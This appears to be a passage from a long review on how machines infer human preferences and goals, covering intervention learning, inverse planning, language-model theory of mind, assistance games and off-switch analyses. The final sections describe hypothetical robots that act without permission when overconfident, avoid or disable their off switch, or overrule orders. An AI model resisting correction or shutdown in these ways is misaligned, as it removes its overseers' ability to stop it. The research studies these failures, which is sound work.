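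Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, tested the method on a physical one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, learns only from the moments when the supervisor is driving. It needed 223 samples of her driving to stop colliding, compared with 311 for the new method, while behaviour cloning was still crashing after 1,680 samples. But HG-DAgger then weaved jerkily through the turn because it had mostly seen emergency recoveries. The researchers' measure of jerkiness was 0.0217 for HG-DAgger, 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for a human driver. With the new method, the car had learned smooth driving partly from the stretches in which nobody corrected it.

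The supervisor in that test had practised intervening consistently. In a simulated race, Spencer and colleagues used a less consistent supervisor, a neural network that often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations. It let some bad driving pass and interrupted some good driving. Both intervention methods learned quickly at first, then stopped improving. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model when people intervene and also learn from the moments when they don't. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough to learn a policy.

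### Assuming the wrong options

A machine can easily misread silence because it may be wrong about whether the person could have acted. Suppose the coffee robot drives over the rug and its owner does nothing. If she was watching with the off switch in her hand, the probability of her doing nothing was 0.88 if she didn't mind and 0.27 if she did. Her inaction would then lower the probability that she minds from 50 to 23 per cent, and five such crossings in total would lower it to 0.3 per cent.

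But if she was upstairs the whole time, doing nothing was her only option. The formula gives a single option a probability of 1 whatever the reward, so the five crossings are no evidence of whether she minds. A robot that wrongly assumed she was watching would be almost certain that she doesn't mind, when the correct probability is still 50 per cent.

Leaving out an option she had also distorts the inference. Suppose she could have pushed the robot round the rug, which would have been worth 1 to her. She then switches it off with probability 0.09 if she doesn't mind the rug and 0.24 if she does, so the button press raises the probability that she minds only to 73 per cent, not 86. If the rug were the only problem, pushing the robot would have been better, so the robot should consider other explanations, such as that she no longer wants coffee. Jeon and colleagues call her choice between kinds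 of signal a "meta-choice" and suggest that robots learn from that choice too.

They warn that it is risky for the machine to have to guess the option set. If its model of the person is wrong, a robot could even learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

### The state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer people's preferences from the state of their environment, without observing any behaviour. For example, if a robot sees a fragile vase still standing in the middle of a room where people have lived for some time, it can infer that they have probably taken care not to knock it over.

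For each candidate reward function, their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state, s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), with the sum running over histories that end in s₀.

It uses maximum causal entropy to assign a probability to each history, and looks for the weights θ that make the present state most likely. Suppose a room has two equally short paths across it, with the vase on one of them. Someone who didn't care about the vase would take each path half the time, so the vase would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten crossings. Someone who cared would nearly always take the other path, so an intact vase is strong evidence that the person cared about it.

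The researchers tested this in small grid worlds, where the robot's instruction left out something the owner, Alice, cared about. They compared it with two methods that discourage side effects without inferring preferences. One penalises any change to the room's features, and the other penalises making situations harder to reach.

| What the robot should do | Penalise changes | Penalise lost options | Infer from the room |
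|---|---|---|---|
| Walk round a vase | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Go on picking apples, as Alice had | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's usual path | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train test, the first method broke the train at once to stop its position from changing. The new method failed the last test because Alice would never have gone near the distant vase, so it would be intact whether or not she cared about it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which she could have walked into the vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) describes a later version that behaves the same way on these tests, including the failure with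 the distant vase.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long a time, it can still learn what to avoid but may miss what she wants. Picking two apples in a few steps suggests that she wants apples, whereas someone who has picked only two in 100 steps can't be very interested in them.

Shah and colleagues gave the robot a complete model of the environment and a list of relevant features, which no real household robot would have. They also point out that some things people value are not the result of human effort. We want the air to contain oxygen, but we didn't put it there, so the method would not infer this preference.

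### Instructions and gaze

Instructions can name an object or a concern directly, but they leave a lot out. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by standing still. Jeon and colleagues' formula can rule out this interpretation because it includes the other things the person might have said. If she had wanted the robot to stand still, she would probably have told it to. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning.

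*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) translates sentences into changes to the cost function that a robot's planner minimises. On tasks where the original planner had failed, one correction raised the success rate to 81 per cent, and two to 93 per cent.

Gaze can also indicate what a person has in mind. In the formula's terms, she chooses where to look from everything in view. Grounding that choice is difficult, since she may glance at her laptop because she wants the robot to bring it, because she fears for its safety or because a message has just arrived. The robot may therefore learn from her gaze which object matters, but not whether to approach or avoid it. Hwang and colleagues, who combine language with demonstrations, suggest doing the same with gaze but have not tested this.

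### Masked IRL

Language can help a robot interpret a demonstration by showing which features to ignore. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes someone on a video call who wants a robot to put coffee on her desk without coming too close to her or her laptop. If she guides the arm along a curved path, she could be avoiding the laptop, staying close to the table or making curved movements.

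Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, uses language models in two steps. If an instruction is vague, such as "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the arm swung away from the table, the model expands the instruction to "Stay away from the table". A language model then marks each of the 19 numbers that describe the scene as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction.

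The training combines maximum entropy IRL with a penalty:

total loss = IRL loss + λ Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j altered) − r(s)|,

where mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not. The penalty discourages the reward from changing when something irrelevant changes. It doesn't forbid this, so the demonstrations can still override a mistaken mark.

The task was to hand over a mug near a table, a laptop and a person. Hwang and colleagues simulated people who liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible sets of preferences. They measured how often the inferred reward picked the better of two new trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15 per cent better on this measure than an earlier method that takes the instruction as another input. The earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Deleting the numbers marked as irrelevant worked poorly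 when the language model did the marking, because a single mistake could remove something essential.

The language model found the intended meaning of vague instructions 76 per cent of the time. Of the numbers the model marked as relevant, the share that were relevant rose from 53 to 71 per cent when the instructions were clarified, but the share of all relevant numbers it found fell from 91 to 88 per cent. With vague instructions, the combined system's win rate was 21 per cent higher than the earlier method's. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, and each simulated person cared about only one feature.

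Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations by guiding a real robot arm by hand. When the robot chose the trajectory with the highest inferred reward, it lost 45 per cent less of the true reward than with the earlier method. With perfect marks, the reduction would have been 59 per cent. The marks came from GPT-4o, so better language models might narrow this gap.

### FLEX

Masked IRL starts with a fixed description of the scene, which may lack something the person cares about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that changes the list of features itself. Suppose someone tells a robot, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model makes up to three edits:

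1. If no existing feature covers the complaint, it adds one, in this case distance from the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. It generalises features to fit the likely reason for the complaint, so distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronics.
3. It removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then estimates the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations, using maximum entropy. Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, says the second step works because language models have learned from the internet that "liquids plus devices leads to things not working" (Chu, 2026, *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands*). The robot can therefore avoid a nearby phone that nobody mentioned.

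The first tests took place on a 9-by-9 grid, where a score of 1 means the best possible route and 0 the worst:

| Method | Needs a new feature | Needs a broader feature | Needs one removed | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Only removes features from a long list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Asks the language model to rewrite the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
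| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed these tests to require particular edits, so methods without those edits predictably did worse. The third row is more informative because that method used the same language model and could make any edit. FLEX outperformed that method by splitting the job into steps.

In simulated tasks with a robot arm, people's corrections arrived in sequences of five. FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. Twelve people then tried FLEX and the two single-edit methods, typing corrections while watching a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both for understanding what they meant, but not for ease of use. The researchers had told them which preference to convey, so the study doesn't show how well FLEX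 would learn people's own preferences.

Those could be harder, because FLEX relies on common sense and fails when someone wants something unusual. For example, if the robot generalised from the laptop to an old phone that the person didn't care about, they might have to correct it again. FLEX also doesn't use what a remark reveals about how strongly the person feels. "Stay even further away from the laptop" adds no feature, so the robot has to learn from demonstrations how much distance the person wants.

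A robot can also ask for the information it lacks. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built one that identifies features that the demonstrations have covered too little, describes them in words and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this method recovered people's rewards significantly better than asking for demonstrations at random.

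## Inferring goals and beliefs while a person acts

A machine that has learned someone's preferences still has to work out what she is doing at the moment. To warn the walker that the pharmacy is about to close, her phone has to infer before she arrives that she is going there. Inverse planning makes this kind of inference by finding which goals would have led a planner to act as the person has so far.

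The mathematics is that of Bayesian IRL, with a goal in place of a reward function:

P(goal | actions so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(a₁ | s₁, goal) × P(a₂ | s₂, goal) × …

There is much less evidence, though, perhaps only three turns from one unfinished walk. Inverse planning makes up for this by considering only a short list of goals and assuming the person is heading fairly directly for one of them.

Suppose the walker goes to the station on nine evenings out of ten and to the pharmacy on the tenth. At one corner she turns left, which takes her a block closer to the pharmacy and a block further from the station. Going straight on would have done the opposite. If each block she walks reduces her reward by 1 and β = 1, the turn has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88 if she is going to the pharmacy and 0.12 if she is going to the station. It therefore raises the probability that she is going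 to the pharmacy from 10 to 45 per cent. A second such turn raises it to 86 per cent and a third to 98 per cent, though she may have reached the pharmacy by then.

The initial 10 per cent comes from her past walks. Long-term learning can therefore supply the prior, which the current walk then updates.

### Watching dots in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and a wall that sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw more of the path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the dot would take from a new starting point.

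The researchers compared these judgements with three versions of inverse planning and a simple rule that the dot is heading for whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Assumption about the dot | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
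| It may stop somewhere on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only its latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did almost as well as the best model. It failed mainly when the latest moves fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one of them. For example, when the dot had gone round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. They had to consider a route the dot didn't take.

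No single version fits all three experiments, so people seem to use different ideas of a goal in different situations. Also, because the dots had no real goals, the correlations show that the models' inferences match people's, but not that the models or people would be right about a real walker.

### When the person is mistaken

These models assume that the dot knows the whole maze, but people often act on false beliefs.

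In the earlier example, quiet was worth either 2 or 6 minutes to the walker, with even odds, and one evening on the quiet street raised the probability of 6 minutes to 73 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that she thinks the short, noisy street is closed. If she thinks so, she will take the quiet one whatever her tastes:

P(quiet street | worth 6) = 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.78

P(quiet street | worth 2) = 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.42

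The probability that quiet is worth 6 minutes now rises only to 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.42), or 65 per cent. Her choice is also evidence about her beliefs, so the probability that she thinks the street is closed rises from 20 to 33 per cent.

More evenings of the same kind don't help much. If her belief lasts, the probability of 6 minutes peaks at 71 per cent after two quiet evenings and then falls, reaching 54 per cent after ten. By then the probability that she thinks the street is closed is 92 per cent, because someone who merely liked quiet would probably have taken the noisy street at least once. After three evenings, an observer who ignored her beliefs would have been 95 per cent sure of the 6 minutes.

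Seeing her go and look would be more informative. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) proposed a model that infers beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a later version with scenes like this one. A student looking for lunch can see a Korean food truck near his office. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and comes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck there, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

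The model treats the student as a planner in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which he sees only part of the state and assigns probabilities to the rest. It assumes that he notices everything in his line of sight, which Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention does not. For a single step, the inference is

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | what he sees, old beliefs) × P(old beliefs, desires).

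Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. A second experiment hid the food carts from the participants, who had to work out where they were from someone's path. The researchers also tested the model with parts removed, and a rule based only on the direction of movement:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
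| Person always knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the estimates of desires worse too, as in the walker's case. The movement rule matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but the researchers had to fit its weights separately for each experiment. They also excluded five of the original 78 scenarios because no rational student would have acted as the student in them did, so the results don't show how well the model handles irrational behaviour.

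### Plans that fail

Working out a full plan for every possible goal soon requires too much computation. It is also unrealistic, since people tend to plan a few steps, act and then plan again. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that a person searches for a plan until they have used up a limited amount of effort. The person then follows this partial plan and searches again when it ends or something unexpected happens.

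Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), represents the observer's uncertainty with particles. Each particle is a guess about the person's goal and current plan, with a weight that shows how well it has done so far:

1. Draw some particles from the prior over goals. The main tests used ten per goal.
2. When a new observation arrives, extend only those plans that have run out.
3. Raise the weights of particles that predicted the observation and lower the others.
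4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, replace unlikely particles with copies of likely ones.

An optional step proposes new goals and plans, so a discarded goal can return if later actions support it. The method takes little computation because most plans don't need extending at any given moment.

One test used a maze in which each key opens only one door. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its first key to get closer to the gem, without collecting the other keys it will need, and gets stuck. SIPS still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, since short-sighted planning explains the wasted key. In a pilot study with eight people, SIPS's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Bayesian IRL treats errors as random actions, so when an agent turned back for a second key, the model interpreted this as a slip and kept favouring the wrong gem.

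Three quarters of the way through each path in this maze, SIPS picked the right gem 74 per cent of the time and took 0.9 seconds per step. Bayesian IRL took 154 seconds and did no better than chance, because its planning calculations never converged. Its accuracy reached 80 per cent when the researchers gave it the paths in advance, which would be impossible in practice. In a much smaller taxi task, where its calculations did converge, it was right 92 per cent of the time at the same stage, compared with 67 per cent for SIPS. The main advantage of SIPS is therefore that it remains fast enough to use in larger problems.

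Most of the test paths came from the planning model that SIPS assumes. On paths from five real people, SIPS was right 79 per cent of the time in the maze and 73 per cent in a puzzle that involved spelling words with blocks.

### Words and open-ended goals

People often say something about what they are doing. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) applies inverse planning to situations described in words. Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS) combines a person's actions with their instructions. As *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) explains, it uses a language model to estimate how likely the person would be to give an instruction under each plan they might have. In simplified form,

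P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal).

After the walker's first left turn, the probability that she was going to the pharmacy was 45 per cent. Suppose she now asks her phone, "Will it still be open?" If someone going to a pharmacy is four times as likely to ask this as someone going to a station, the probability rises to 77 per cent.

Inverse planning has traditionally needed a person to write the list of possible goals, which is feasible for a maze but not for a kitchen. If someone is walking to the library and the library isn't on the list, the method can't infer the right goal. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) instead generates candidate goals from what someone has done so far. In a word-building game, a block marked "i" on top of one marked "n" suggests the word "pink", and a particle method checks this guess against the player's next moves.

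Researchers also usually supply the list of actions the person could have taken instead. According to *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), standard tests therefore skip the step of coming up with these alternatives, which people have to do for themselves. The paper uses language models to suggest and evaluate them.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) presents BALI, a system for a robot that helps someone cook. The person might say "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetch oats and fruit. A language model then lists and scores dishes that fit both, such as oatmeal or a parfait, and revises the list after each action. The robot can also ask a question, such as whether the dish should be warm or chilled. It chooses the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most,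 and asks only if it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting. The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and then declines.

The researchers simulated 967 cooking sessions in which the robot didn't know the list of possible recipes. These are the results with a small language model:

| Method | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Unnecessary steps |
|---|---|---|---|
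| Language model given preferences only | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
| BALI without questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |

Combining words and actions hardly improved the robot's best guess, but it more than halved the number of unnecessary steps. Most of the improvement in the best guess came from asking questions, about two per session. A larger language model raised accuracy to 79 per cent.

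The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The team ran three further trials with real people from their research group, who had to say aloud what they were doing so that the robot didn't need to recognise their actions. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to respond at each step. In one trial, a person who had asked for "something quick" began making a smoothie, and the robot started blending before they had fetched all the ingredients.

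### How language models do on their own

Psychologists call the ability to track other people's mental states theory of mind. A classic test describes someone who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and asks what that person thinks is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski (2024) had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that language models couldn't have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But Ullman (2023) found that GPT-3.5 often failed after small changes that removed the false belief, such as making the bag transparent, apparently because it had learned what answer such stories usually require.

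ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for these weaknesses systematically by searching for stories that are especially hard to follow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on these stories, and that training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Because the stories were selected to be difficult, the low scores are weak evidence of how often the models would fail in ordinary use. The improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the way the program builds its stories.

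A correct answer may not depend on any special ability to reason about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the inner workings of two open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. They tested the models on false beliefs, outdated photographs and tasks with no natural language. They conclude that general-purpose mechanisms contribute to the models' success, though mechanisms specific to beliefs may also exist. Separating an outdated picture of the world from its current state helps a program understand the walker, but the program must also infer from her route that her picture is outdated.

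Goal recognition tests the second skill more directly. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, gave four language models the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals and between 10 and 100 per cent of someone's actions. The comparison was a conventional program that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many have occurred. An answer was correct if the true goal was among those with the highest score:

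| Method | 10% of actions | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 7% | 25% |

The first column overstates how well the language models did, because with a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 named an average of nearly five goals as equally likely, while the conventional program named 1.3. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed as it received more evidence, which suggests that it relied on which goals seemed plausible from the start. A much smaller OpenAI model did better than GPT-5.4, the company's frontier model at the time. In the hardest problems, which involved robots moving containers, GPT-5.4 identified the goal only 54 per cent of the time, even after receiving the complete plan.

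The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, so writing the explanation could not improve the scores. Gusmão and colleagues also used familiar puzzles with their usual names. Earlier researchers found that language models plan far worse when these names are disguised, so the models may do worse on unfamiliar problems.

### Language models inside inverse planning

Language models can supply the parts of inverse planning that researchers used to write by hand. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes two early examples, BIP-ALM and LIMP. Both need a person to specify which mental states matter for a given type of question. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this step too.

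Given a story and a question, AutoToM uses a language model to list the events and suggest a minimal set of mental states. The language model then proposes a few possible values for each one and estimates the probabilities that connect them, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. If the answer is too uncertain, AutoToM adds another mental state or an earlier event and tries again. It chooses between these versions by the score

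U = −(entropy of the answer) − α × (number of mental states),

where entropy measures uncertainty and α sets the penalty for complexity.

In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them. AutoToM's initial model leaves out her actions and gives a 50 per cent chance that she thinks the roses are fresh. Once the model includes her goal and actions, AutoToM infers that she doesn't know about the damage.

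The researchers used GPT-4o inside AutoToM and compared the results with GPT-4o on its own:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM (open-ended stories) | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA (video and long texts) | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM (several people, video and text) | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 50.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 63.4% | 80.9% |

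When a person specified the mental states, the average was only slightly higher, at 82.7 per cent. Explicit inference helped most with long or complicated material. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones might gain less. AutoToM stops once its confidence is high enough, but its answer can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes generates irrelevant possibilities or estimates probabilities wrongly, and the method needs several calls to the model for each question.

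That is too slow for a robot that has to update its guess after every movement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, therefore train a small language model to do the inference in one pass. It watches part of a task and proposes several goals or beliefs, mᵢ, with probabilities qᵢ. Its training reward is

Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ.

The first part is high if the proposals are plausible and would explain the person's actions, according to a planner or another language model. The second part is the entropy, which discourages the model from settling on one explanation too early. The training data doesn't need labels for what people were thinking. In grid worlds and simulated households, MindZero was faster and more accurate than explicit inverse planning, and it also helped participants in a user study.

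But a system trained without labels inherits any errors in the planner. If the planner assumes that people always know which streets are open, the reward will favour attributing the walker's detour to a love of quiet, and more recordings of her walks won't correct this error.

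## Acting on an uncertain estimate of what a person wants

A machine that is uncertain what someone wants can average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and choose the policy that does best on the average. This is optimal if the machine will learn nothing more about the reward. Usually it can learn more by asking, waiting or letting the person correct it, so it has to weigh an action's results against the information it would gain about the reward.

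### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined learning and acting in a single problem, the assistance game. It extends the MDP to two players, a human and a robot:

- Both choose actions, and the next state depends on both choices.
- Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ stands for what the human wants.
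- Both know the prior probability of each θ, but only the human knows the true one.
- Both see the state and each other's actions.

In an assistance game, the shared reward means that the robot's objective is always for the person to get what she wants. This corrects a flaw in the simplest use of IRL, where the robot adopts the inferred reward function as its own. If such a robot watched its owner every morning and inferred a desire for coffee, its objective would be to drink coffee itself.

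A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises expected total reward. Games in which two players hold private information are generally very hard to solve. Here θ is the only private information, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a POMDP with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ. They proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current state and its own probabilities for θ. But the solution assumes that both players follow a plan they agreed on in advance, and engineers can program only the robot.

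### Why people teach

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. Someone who knows a robot is learning from her may do better by acting differently.

In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

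Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

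If the robot knows she is teaching, it should conclude from one of each only that θ is somewhere in that range. From two staples, it should conclude that θ is below 0.45, because someone closer to indifference would have made one of each. If it assumed that she was simply making what she liked best, it would interpret one of each as proof that θ is exactly 0.5.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a version of the softmax rule that covers teaching:

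P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(βQ(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The new term, b, is her estimate of the robot's current probabilities for θ. Q therefore includes the value of changing those probabilities. They criticise earlier work for assuming that she can observe them directly. In their method, she infers them from the robot's past actions, using particles much as SIPS does for goals. They report better results than three earlier methods in two cooperative tasks, though teaching fails if her choices are too random to distinguish one preference from another.

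Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps a robot learn preferences, using simulated people who steered the robot around a grid. The robot inferred the rewards with maximum entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random starting point. An ordinary expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teacher also visited other good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert. It learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations, since a perfectly optimal path could fit many preferences. But the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used, and most real people would not.

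### The off-switch game

A machine can learn something about what a person wants when the person presses its off switch, but only if the machine has left the switch working. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study a robot that can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the action's value as drawn at random and known only to the person.

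Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she makes no errors, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If she makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

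This falls to 2 at e = 0.4, so above that error rate the robot does better by acting without her permission. If she chose at random (e = 0.5), deferring would yield only 1.

The threshold depends on how sure the robot is. If the stakes are equal on both sides and the probability p that the action is good is at least 0.5, deferring is better as long as the person's error rate, e, is below the robot's own, 1 − p. A robot that is 90 per cent sure should defer only to someone who errs less than 10 per cent of the time.

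Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot deferring to a perfectly rational person never does worse than if it acted without asking or switched itself off, and does strictly better if it thinks the action it is considering could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person might make a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

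They also analyse a Boltzmann-rational person. If the robot's estimate of the action's value, U, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her corrections had nothing to do with that value, like a power cut.

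Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. The game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

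### When the estimate is wrong

The incentive to defer depends on the robot's probabilities being right. Suppose a faulty prior makes it 99 per cent sure that the action is good, when the correct figure is still 60 per cent, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting yields 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the correct probability, acting yields 2 and deferring 5.5.

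In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) uses a programming error to illustrate the problem. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds. In 10 per cent of robots, a wrong sign makes the −50 look like +54. These robots always take the risky action, since it looks better than the safe one in both cases. They lose 50 in 5 per cent of all games, and this average loss of 2.5 per game outweighs the gains from the other games. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because no order from the person could change which action looks better to the robot.

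If engineers instead hard-wire the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. This yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey considers rewarding robots for accepting shutdown. If the reward is too large, even working robots shut themselves down. If it only makes up for what they would lose, they still avoid the switch whenever doing so has even a small benefit. Carey therefore argues for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

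A robot can also be wrong because its model leaves out something the person cares about. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that receive an order at every step and infer the person's preferences from those orders. A robot with the right model eventually does better than one that always obeys, because it can overrule the person's mistaken orders.

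A robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, a woman might order a robot to take a longer, quieter route. If the robot's model includes only distance, no preference for shorter routes can explain the order, so the robot may treat it as a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did less harm, because they made the robot more obedient at first and it still learned the right preferences eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

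They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks whether it could have made sense of each order taken alone. If it often could not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. The test greatly reduced the harm from missing features, but Carey describes an error it would not catch. If a robot cannot tell two actions apart, it may predict every order correctly and then carry out the wrong action each time.

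### When each side knows something the other doesn't

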